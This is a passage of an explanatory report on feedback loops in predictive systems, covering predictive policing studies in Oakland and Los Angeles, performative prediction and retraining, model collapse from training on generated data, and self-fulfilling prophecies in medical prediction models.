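The researchers also ran the urn model with estimates from Oakland. They compared the region with the most recorded drug crime to the region with the second most, and then to one chosen at random. The two rows for uncorrected patrols below follow from their theory, and their simulations were consistent with it.

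| The most-recorded region's share of | Compared with second place | Compared with a random region |
|---|---:|---:|
| Past police records | 62% | 99% |
| Estimated drug crime | 57% | 61% |
| Patrols, using discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols, with reported crimes given equal weight | 60% | 66% |
| Patrols after the correction | about 57% | about 61% |

With reports included, the remaining error is only three to five percentage points, but this assumes that people report crime at the true rate everywhere. People who distrust the police may not call them, and heavy patrolling might affect that trust. In the simulations of PredPol's algorithm, which is more complicated than the urn model, even a large number of reported incidents did not stop the runaway effect.

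Drug possession has no victim who calls the police, so nearly all records of it come from police activity. This makes Oakland's drug arrests close to a worst case of the feedback loop between police records and patrols. Burglary is much less exposed to this loop because victims often report it.

### The Los Angeles field experiment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day's map was randomly selected to be either the forecasting algorithm's or a police analyst's, and the officers did not know which they had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and were based mostly on crimes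 reported by the public.

The ethnic mix of arrests was almost the same with either map.

| Division | Who chose the boxes | Arrests | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Foothill | Analyst | 1,016 | 12% | 69% | 20% |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 1,092 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 1,614 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 1,531 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
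| Southwest | Analyst | 2,840 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 2,702 | 67% | 30% | 3% |

But these totals cover whole divisions, and only about 3% of the arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days were inside the boxes, so even a large change there would hardly show in the table. The ethnic mix of arrests inside the boxes also did not differ significantly, but the numbers were small. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 70% of 102 arrests on analyst days and 76% of 208 on algorithm days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

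When the algorithm chose the boxes, arrests inside them roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill.

The study provides little evidence about feedback over time. Both kinds of map drew on the division's crime records, so anything that patrols added to those records on an algorithm day could also influence the analyst's map the next day. Comparing the two kinds of day would miss a distortion that slowly built up in the shared records. Each division's trial also lasted less than eight months.

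The study also could not show whether the arrests were biased under both maps, or whether officers stopped and searched more people without arresting them. Brantingham and Mohler had a financial interest in the result because they co-founded PredPol and were directors of it, as Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version. They still warn that pessimism may be justified if a system uses data on arrests, or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. Doubling the arrests inside the boxes would matter much more if the system used those arrests to choose the next day's boxes.

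The Oakland and Los Angeles results are consistent. In Oakland, Lum and Isaac studied a system trained on drug records and assumed that patrols would add to those records. The Los Angeles system used mostly reports from victims, which largely avoids this feedback loop.

### Where police use these systems now

Evidence from real deployments shows unequal targeting more clearly than it shows feedback. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed predictions that PredPol had made for police forces and found that the software was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. Feedback could produce this pattern, but so could real differences in crime or in how often people report it.

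PredPol later changed its name to Geolitica and then closed. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that Geolitica's customers were moving to another company, SoundThinking, which said it had not bought the crime prediction code. Plainfield officials told The Markup that they had never used PredPol's software to direct patrols. If that is true, even biased forecasts could not have distorted Plainfield's records.

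Other US departments stopped using such systems for different reasons. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, says Hagerstown cancelled its software in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions. Presumably the records gave the station's address instead of where the crime happened. Pittsburgh suspended its programme in 2020 over concerns about racial bias.

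Police elsewhere still use predictions or plan to. Amnesty International UK's *UK police forces supercharging racism*, published in February 2025, found that at least 33 UK forces had used predictive systems, 32 of them to forecast or profile places. In August 2025, the UK government announced an AI-supported crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* relayed a report by 404 Media in September 2026 that the US Border Patrol analyses people's financial activity and passes the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

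The case for forecasting is that crime clusters. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) argues that sending patrols to small, high-crime areas is supported by some of the best evidence in criminology, and that forecasting can extend this practice if police check that it works. A police force that ignored its records would waste patrols. The urn model gives police a reason to record how they found each crime, but it doesn't show that they should stop using crime data.

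### Five kinds of feedback loop

Lenders and employers face similar feedback loops. Pagan and colleagues classified these loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. They also simulated one example of each type on an online platform that recommends content to two groups of users.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending or hiring example | Result in the platform simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
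| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group that a bank often refuses stop applying | One group fell from about half of users to 9% |
| Individual | The person | A rejected job applicant misses out on experience and becomes less qualified | The groups' interests moved further apart |
| Feature | The recorded information about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | An initial measurement error disappeared |
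| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer sees the job performance only of people it hired | Errors shrank quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | An accurate model became inaccurate |

In these simulations, the sampling, individual and outcome loops made things worse, while the feature loop corrected an error and the model loop eventually did too. But each simulation covered only one scenario, and the same kind of loop can have the opposite effect elsewhere. For example, the urn is also a model loop, but it amplifies small differences.

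A more useful test is whether a wrong decision produces evidence that it was wrong. If a bank wrongly approves a loan, the borrower defaults and the bank can learn from the mistake. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it never finds out. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcome data exist only for cases that received a particular decision, here approval. The outcome loop is worse because it can make a wrong prediction come true.

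Several loops can operate at once and push the forecast in different directions. Suppose patrols deter burglars. Fewer victims then call from the patrolled area, so its forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere. This is an individual loop, because the decision changes what potential offenders do. If officers also find and record more minor offences in the same area, the model loop pushes the forecast up. The overall effect depends on whether patrols prevent more recorded crime than they add to the records.

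Engineers call an amplifying loop positive and a dampening one negative, but other writers use the same words for good and bad effects, so "amplifying" and "dampening" are clearer. A loop can reach a stable state without being accurate, as with the platform that lost most of one group and the urn with equal crime. Pagan and colleagues note that any of the five loops can lead to performative prediction, in which using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. Whether retraining then improves the model depends partly on how strongly people's behaviour responds to it.

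### Records that outlast the system

A system's records stay in the database after it is switched off. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but the software sent North 90% of last year's 1,000 patrols. If each patrol recorded one incident, the police now have 900 records from North and 100 from South. If an analyst replaces the software and plans patrols from the same records, the analyst will probably send most of them to North again. Lum and Isaac note that analysts have long used the same data that forecasting software would use, often with unequal results.

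If the police instead split the next year's patrols equally, they will add 500 records from each district, and North will still have 70% of the total. After five years of equal patrols, it will have 57%. A system that uses only the last 180 days of records, as Ensign and colleagues did in their PredPol simulations, would drop the old records much sooner. But that helps only if the old records no longer influence where patrols go. Otherwise, the police replace each expired record with a new one from the same district.

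HRDAG points out that even initially representative crime data will become unrepresentative once police use the algorithm, if patrols find additional crime in the places it targets.

A police force could repair some of the damage by applying Ensign and colleagues' correction to old records, but it would need to know which crimes officers discovered on patrol, which ones the public reported and how often patrols visited each area. A database that contains only the date, place and type of each crime lacks this information. The police would know that some of their records were distorted but not by how much, like the company that couldn't tell which payments relied on a supplier's false bank details.

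Records can also carry the distortion into a different system. In 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him not to commit more crimes. He was one of about 400 people on a list that police had compiled by analysing locations and arrests. An arrest made because software sent a patrol to a street could still count against someone on such a list long after the police had cancelled the software.

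Google Flu Trends had a similar problem. It estimated the spread of flu from people's searches and overestimated it from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame a change to another Google product, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. Removing the suggestions would prevent more of these searches, but those already recorded would still look just like searches by people with flu.

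If perfect patrol logs show that 1,000 patrols in North and 100 in South each found a crime 10% of the time, the police can work out that the two districts have similar crime rates. But they still can't identify the offences in South that nobody saw or reported, or help the victims.

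## Does repeated retraining correct errors or amplify them?

When a model's predictions become less accurate, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data. This works well if the predictions don't affect the data. A weather model that forecasts too much rain improves when its developers retrain it on data from the dry days that followed, because the forecast didn't influence the rain. But retraining can fail when the predictions affect the data, as with the policing urn and the lender whose higher interest rates cause defaults.

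In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. They study an organisation that repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data and retrains the model on them. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its use produces the same model. The organisation then has no reason to change it, since no other model would fit those data better.

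### Feedback in one line

Suppose a video platform predicts how many thousand views a video will get next week, and promotes videos with higher predictions more heavily. The video would get m thousand views without promotion, and each predicted view brings in a further a views. If the platform retrains every week on the latest count, then

next prediction = m + a × current prediction.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the same equation for the time people spend watching a video. The table shows the predictions when m is 10 and the first prediction is zero.

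| Rounds of retraining | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 159 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 99.5 | 11,639 |

Suppose m is the number of views an item would get without any effect from the prediction, and a is the number of extra views each predicted view brings in. A prediction is stable if it equals m plus a times itself, which gives m/(1 − a). With m = 10, the stable prediction is 20 at a = 0.5 and 100 at a = 0.9. At a = 1.1, each predicted view brings in more than one extra view, so the prediction grows with each retraining until the platform runs out of viewers.

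Whether retraining corrects an error depends on whether the error happens once or keeps happening. Suppose that a is 0.5 and a glitch at launch makes the first prediction 28 instead of 20. The error of 8 falls to 4 after one round, then to 2 and then to 1, so retraining corrects it. Now suppose instead that a counting fault adds one thousand views to the records every week. Each week's prediction contains the new error plus a times last week's, so the total approaches

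1 + a + a² + a³ + … = 1/(1 − a).

The constant error doubles at a = 0.5, where the prediction settles at 22 instead of 20, and grows tenfold at a = 0.9, where it settles at 110 instead of 100. If the platform retrains more often, its prediction reaches the same wrong value sooner.

In this example the error is 10% of the correct stable prediction at either value of a, because feedback multiplies the genuine views as well as the error. The amplification matters more when people compare videos. If two videos are equally popular and the fault affects only one, their predictions differ by one thousand views without feedback and by ten thousand at a = 0.9.

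Feedback can also reduce errors. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it, so a, the change in the outcome per unit change in the prediction, is negative. At a = −0.5, a constant error shrinks to two thirds of its size. But when a is below −1, the outcome changes by more than the prediction did, and the predictions swing up and down by more each round.

### When retraining settles down

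Real models have many parameters, and people can respond to them in complicated ways. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining still converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold and the feedback is weak enough. The conditions refer to the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (ε) | Changing the model's parameters by some amount changes the data by at most ε times that amount |
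| Smoothness (β) | Changing the data or the parameters by some amount changes the slope of the loss by at most β times that amount |
| Strong convexity (γ) | The loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, like a bowl, so a small change in the data can't move its lowest point far |

The earth mover's distance measures the change in the data here. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. Retraining converges if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, because each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most ρ times its previous size. In the video example with squared error, ρ is the absolute value of a. Reducing the distance to the stable model to 1% of its starting value takes seven rounds at ρ = 0.5 and 44 at ρ = 0.9.

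Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped. The best parameter is always at one end of the permitted range, so retraining jumps between the two ends, −1 and 1, forever, however weak the feedback is.

The requirement is less strict if some of the change in the data is unrelated to the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if outside causes always account for at least 20% of the change, ρ falls by 20%, so a value of 1.1 becomes 0.88 and retraining converges. But outside changes also move the stable point, so the model may need continued retraining to keep up with it.

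### How a cutoff can break the loop

A decision threshold can violate the sensitivity condition. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. One group of similar students has a 40% chance without help and a 70% chance with it. The first model correctly predicts their 40% chance without help, so the school helps them and 70% graduate. After retraining, the model predicts 70% for the next such group, so the school gives that group no help and 40% graduate. Each further retraining switches the prediction between 40% and 70%, and the school's response makes it wrong each time.

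No stable prediction exists in this case. Any prediction below 50% leads to a 70% graduation rate, and any other prediction leads to 40%. Raising the prediction from 49.9% to 50.1% therefore lowers the graduation rate by 30 points, and no finite ε allows such a jump. If the cutoff were 80% instead, the school would keep helping these students and a prediction of 70% would be stable. The problem arises only when the cutoff lies between the two graduation rates.

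Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the chance of graduating jumps at such a cutoff. Doctors who treat only patients above a certain risk score can create the same kind of jump. The school could end the cycle by recording who received help and predicting each student's chance of graduating without it, but it would need results from similar students who got no help.

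### Why a stable model may still be harmful

Stability means that a model fits the data it produces, which may include harm that it caused. Suppose 20% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the default rate because the lender charges more. The stable prediction is 20%/(1 − 0.2) = 25%. A quarter of the borrowers then default, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but a fifth of those defaults would not have happened without the model's predictions. Retraining will never reveal these extra defaults. A clinical model that guides treatment can similarly be both accurate and harmful.

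Perdomo and colleagues contrast the stable model with the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss after people have responded to it. When feedback is weak, the two models are close. But the optimal model isn't necessarily better for the people it affects, because making people more predictable can also lower the loss. With squared error, the optimal prediction for these borrowers is about 17%, which lowers their interest and reduces defaults to 23%. For a group in which 60% would default anyway, the same calculation gives a prediction of 83% and raises defaults to 77%, compared with 75% under the stable model.

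A stable model can even be the worst one available by the organisation's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example. In one version, the model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, retraining multiplies it by 0.8, and the loss after deployment is −0.3θ², where lower is better. An organisation that starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.3. On the data it has collected, the retrained model would have a loss of −0.32, so the update looks like an improvement, but after deployment the loss is about −0.19. Each later update also looks like an improvement but raises the loss, and θ approaches its stable value of zero, where the loss is highest.

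Miller and colleagues show that this can happen when ρ is between 0.5 and 1, a range in which the convergence theorem holds. They recommend estimating how the data respond to different models and then choosing a model with that response in mind. This requires deploying several models to see how people respond, which is easier to justify for video recommendations than for loans.

### What if the feedback is strong?

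When ρ is above 1, stable models still exist under mild assumptions, but retraining may never reach one. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method for that, so other methods are unlikely to do much better than retraining in general. The difficulty begins almost as soon as ρ passes 1, even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. But this is a worst-case result for models with many parameters. In the video example, simple algebra gives the stable point for any a except 1.

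Hardt controls strong feedback by adding a penalty for large predictions. One version of the penalty halves every prediction, so the equation for a = 1.1 becomes

next prediction = (m + 1.1 × current prediction)/2.

The prediction for a video with m = 10 now settles at about 11, and for one with m = 20 at about 22. Actual views are twice the predictions, but the ranking is correct. That is enough to choose which video to show first, though a lender that sets interest rates also needs the predicted values to be accurate. The ranking can also be wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. The prediction for a better video with m = 12 but a = 0.5 would settle at 8, below the one for the video with m = 10.

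Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and gives a video's quality as an example. A constant counting fault doesn't depend on the model either, so retraining converges on the fault along with the quality. Neither the penalty nor more data of the same kind can separate the two.

The platform can, however, measure its own influence. In the column for a = 1.1, the first three predictions are 10, 21 and 33.1. They rise by 11 and then by 12.1, so dividing the second increase by the first gives a = 1.1. Subtracting 1.1 × 10 from 21 then gives m = 10. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the platform's influence if the feedback stays constant. If viewers' tastes change in the meantime, the ratio no longer isolates that influence.

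Farina and Perdomo instead let an organisation switch at random between several models. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower overall loss on the data the mixture produced. For any convex loss, a stable mixture exists no matter how people respond, and common methods such as gradient descent find one.

In the school example, retraining on the results of all past years, instead of only the latest, ends the large swings in the prediction and keeps it close to 50%. The prediction is just below the cutoff in about a third of years and just above it in the rest, so the graduation rate averages 50%, as predicted. But whether a student gets help depends on the year. If the school helped these students every year, 70% would graduate.

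Finding a stable mixture takes many deployments, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number to roughly d × log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the error the organisation will accept. For 20 parameters and an error of 0.01 this is about 92, though the formula omits constants and smaller factors that could change the figure considerably. They also prove that when e is very small, no method can do much better in the worst case. Guaranteeing a stable mixture is therefore realistic for a small credit model but not for one with millions of parameters. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

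### Models trained on model output

Generative models, which produce data such as text or images, enter a feedback loop when their output becomes training data for later models. A normal distribution, or bell curve, is a very simple generative model. Suppose someone fits one to 100 people's heights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. They then draw 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat.

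The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean lies in the middle of the sample, the distances are slightly too small, and the expected variance is only 99% of the true one. Each generation loses another 1% on average, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. If the original heights had a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 2.3% of people were taller than 190 cm. With 37% of the variance and the same mean, only about 0.05% would be. The mean also drifts, typically by about 8 cm up or down.

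Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. The variance averaged over many runs stays the same only because a few runs end up with a very large variance, while in a typical run it falls by about 1% per generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what probably happens in a single run, since an AI developer trains one sequence of models and can't average over thousands.

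When data falls into separate categories, retraining can eliminate a category entirely. Suppose one in 100 patient records mentions a rare disease. A random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, a model that reproduces the sample's proportions gives the disease a probability of zero, so the disease never appears in the model's output or in that of any later generation trained only on that output. This is an example of what Shumailov and colleagues call "irreversible defects". They distinguish early collapse, in which rare cases begin to disappear, from late collapse, in which the output barely resembles the original data.

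Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They trained the first generation on the real text and each later one on text generated by its predecessor. The output became more concentrated on text to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also included some that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) review an earlier version of the experiment in *Position*. They note that the models' perplexity on real text, which measures how poorly they predict it, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance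 fell only slightly.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the height example, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each model's output to it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when new output replaced the old data, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated. Models still got worse when the old data were replaced with a growing amount of generated text, so having more data wasn't the whole explanation.

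They also derived exact results for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Generation | Replace with the same amount of output | Replace with a growing amount of output | Keep everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When every generation's data are kept for training, the tenth generation's output makes up only a tenth of the total. Its random noise therefore affects the model a tenth as much as it would if the model were trained on that output alone, and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. Over all generations, the squared error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. The squared error therefore levels off about 64% above its starting value.

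Results varied more for other kinds of model. As the data accumulated, the error stayed roughly constant for a model of molecular shapes but kept rising slowly for a model of faces, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The average error can therefore look acceptable while unusual features disappear. The children's stories were also an easy test, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" ones.

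Accumulation has a further drawback when the original data contain a systematic error. Hardt analysed this with unlimited samples to exclude random noise. Suppose a tenth of each round's new data is accurate and the rest comes from the latest model. If the developer trains only on the new data, the error falls by 10% a round and halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all the data, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Keeping old data prevents random errors from building up but makes systematic errors last longer, just as old patrol records continue to influence a police forecast.

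### What counts as collapse?

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. One team trained an image model whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. This result counts as collapse under some definitions but not others, so the team called it collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

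Schaeffer and colleagues argue that catastrophic collapse is unlikely in practice because developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model. In a simple mathematical model with separate categories, they calculate that the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. With the amount of text now available, developers could therefore train trillions of models before noticing collapse begin. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some rare data to disappear, but consider it unclear how much or how fast. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this paper and the accumulation experiments, so the two are not independent.

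Other damage can appear much sooner. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 32,768 real photographs, then trained each later model only on its predecessor's output. The first models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy their training images. The generated images had gathered into many tight clusters, which were easier to memorise, though their variance had not vanished. Choosing a more varied set of training images for each round slowed the shift towards copying.

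*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which larger models or datasets amplified collapse. However, in a theoretical model of how language structure develops, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* found that generations trained on generated data can settle on a well-structured dataset instead of deteriorating. As with a stable prediction, stability doesn't guarantee that the dataset matches the original.

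Developers also train on output from other companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network of models and data sources. A model collapses if it takes data from a source that receives no stable data, either directly or through other models. Stable data can be real data or the output of a fixed model trained on real data. In their example, one model learns from both a fixed, reliable source and a second model that trains only on its own output. The first model collapses because the second model's errors keep growing. A developer would therefore need to know where both its own data and its suppliers' data come from.

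### Is the damage permanent if the original data survive?

A developer who still has the original records can recover from model collapse by training a new model on them. This takes time and money but restores what the collapsed model had lost. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that recovery from collapse is "nearly impossible", which is true if only the collapsed model and its output remain. Once the rare disease has disappeared from both, nothing in them indicates that it ever existed.

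The developer may not need to start again. In Hardt's analysis, training on a mixture of 10% real data and 90% output from the latest model gradually removes the error from any starting point, including a model that has lost whole categories. After 44 rounds, only 1% of the error remains. If the real data come from a finite archive, retraining can recover only what the archive contains, so a disease that the original sample missed won't come back.

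The archive is also useful only if someone can tell which data are original. A developer who stored real and generated text together without labels may not be able to separate them later. Xie and Hu describe proposals to watermark generated content so developers can filter it out, but watermarks can't be added to text already in circulation. Dated copies from before generative models became common are a safer reference, although they don't cover later events. Other developers may also have trained on the defective output, and the original developer can't repair their models.

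Archived data cannot solve the problem of selective labels, because a lender never had repayment records for the people it refused. If higher interest pushed a borrower into default, retraining on older data improves the next model but does not help that borrower.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write its discharge notes and later trains the next version on those notes. The hospital can rebuild the earlier model because it still has the notes doctors wrote before the change. But for patients treated since then, the AI's note may be the only account of the visit. If that note left out a symptom nobody recorded elsewhere, the hospital can't recover it from the old notes.

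## How can a harmful system look accurate, and which tests reveal it?

If a hospital stops treating patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will die and the model will look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which this happens. Such a prophecy harms a group of patients without lowering the score the hospital uses to check the model.

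### The radiotherapy example

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it doesn't extend the other patients' lives at all, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the people it was helping.

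Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it treats everyone, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive six months. After it follows the model and stops treating the fast-tumour group, only 20 patients in that group survive six months.

A common score for such models is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures discrimination, or how well a model separates people with different outcomes. The AUC is the chance that the model predicted better survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

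Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones. The model therefore ranks 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs correctly and ties on 48%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. After the change, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones. The model now ranks 50% of the pairs correctly and ties on about 42%, so the AUC is about 0.71.

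| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-tumour survivors | Fast-tumour survivors | Deaths among 200 patients | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours (the model's policy) | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Only fast tumours | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| No one | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |

The model's policy saves no more lives than giving no one radiotherapy, and half the patients still suffer the side effects. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have halved the number of treatments without causing more deaths, but a centre that chose its policy by AUC would reject that policy.

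### When a higher score means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that it now treats one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, the new policy harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that was helping them or starts one that makes them worse. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past data.

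If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with good predicted outcomes, and the treatment doesn't make either group worse, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. So a hospital that rations a useful treatment this way will never see a drop in AUC that could alert it to the problem. Whether a change in the AUC is good or bad depends on what the hospital did before deployment.

| Who the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
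|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A useful model can therefore look as if it is failing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes models that predict which patients will return to hospital, so that staff can intervene. Suppose 100 high-risk patients have a 30% chance of returning and 100 low-risk patients have a 10% chance. Nurses start visiting the high-risk patients at home, which cuts their chance to 15%. The number who return falls from 40 to 25, but the AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that stops using models when their AUC falls would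 stop using this one and keep the radiotherapy model.

### Calibration and retraining

A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. The radiotherapy model's predictions of 60% and 40% were well calibrated at first. After the change, only 20% of the fast-tumour patients survived, so a calibration check would have shown a problem that the AUC didn't.

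If the centre responds to the alarm by retraining the model on the latest patients, as is usually advised, the model will predict 20% for fast tumours. Its predictions will be accurate again, but the same patients will still go without treatment, and later checks will find nothing wrong. The model will then be performatively stable, so further retraining won't change it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. Such a model therefore hasn't improved survival for either group. They conclude that it is useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far, because a model that withdrew radiotherapy only from slow-tumour patients would stay calibrated and spare them the side effects, an outcome it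 doesn't predict.

The theorem compares one policy with the next, so the result depends on the starting point. The retrained radiotherapy model passes both tests if the centre takes its "historical" data from after the first model's launch, because the retrained model has changed nothing since then and the baseline already includes the patients the first model harmed.

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, but their guidance focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that followed this guidance could therefore fail to detect any of the deaths in the example.

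### Evidence from hospitals

These results come from theorems and simulations, not patient data. The simulations varied the size of the groups, the effect of the treatment and the difference in effect between groups. Harmful prophecies appeared without extreme values, so they can arise under ordinary conditions, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The results don't show how many hospitals have harmed patients this way.

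Doctors make the type of decision the theorem covers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid aggressive treatment they expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to everyone with a predicted survival below 10%, and stem-cell transplant patients fall in that group, their survival may get worse without it. The machines may meanwhile improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital won't find out.

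Sometimes it is impossible to tell afterwards whether a prediction was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients who die after doctors predict they won't recover and withdraw life support. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, where the prediction changes the outcome, from operative ones, where it changes only how the outcome comes about. For a coma patient, a transformative prophecy is a fatal mistake and an operative one is a correct prognosis, but in both cases the record shows a prediction that the patient wouldn't recover, followed by death.

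*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Such patients can show that a prediction was too pessimistic. But doctors presumably treated them because they saw some reason for hope, so these patients may not resemble others with a poor prognosis.

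### Outcomes that nobody observes

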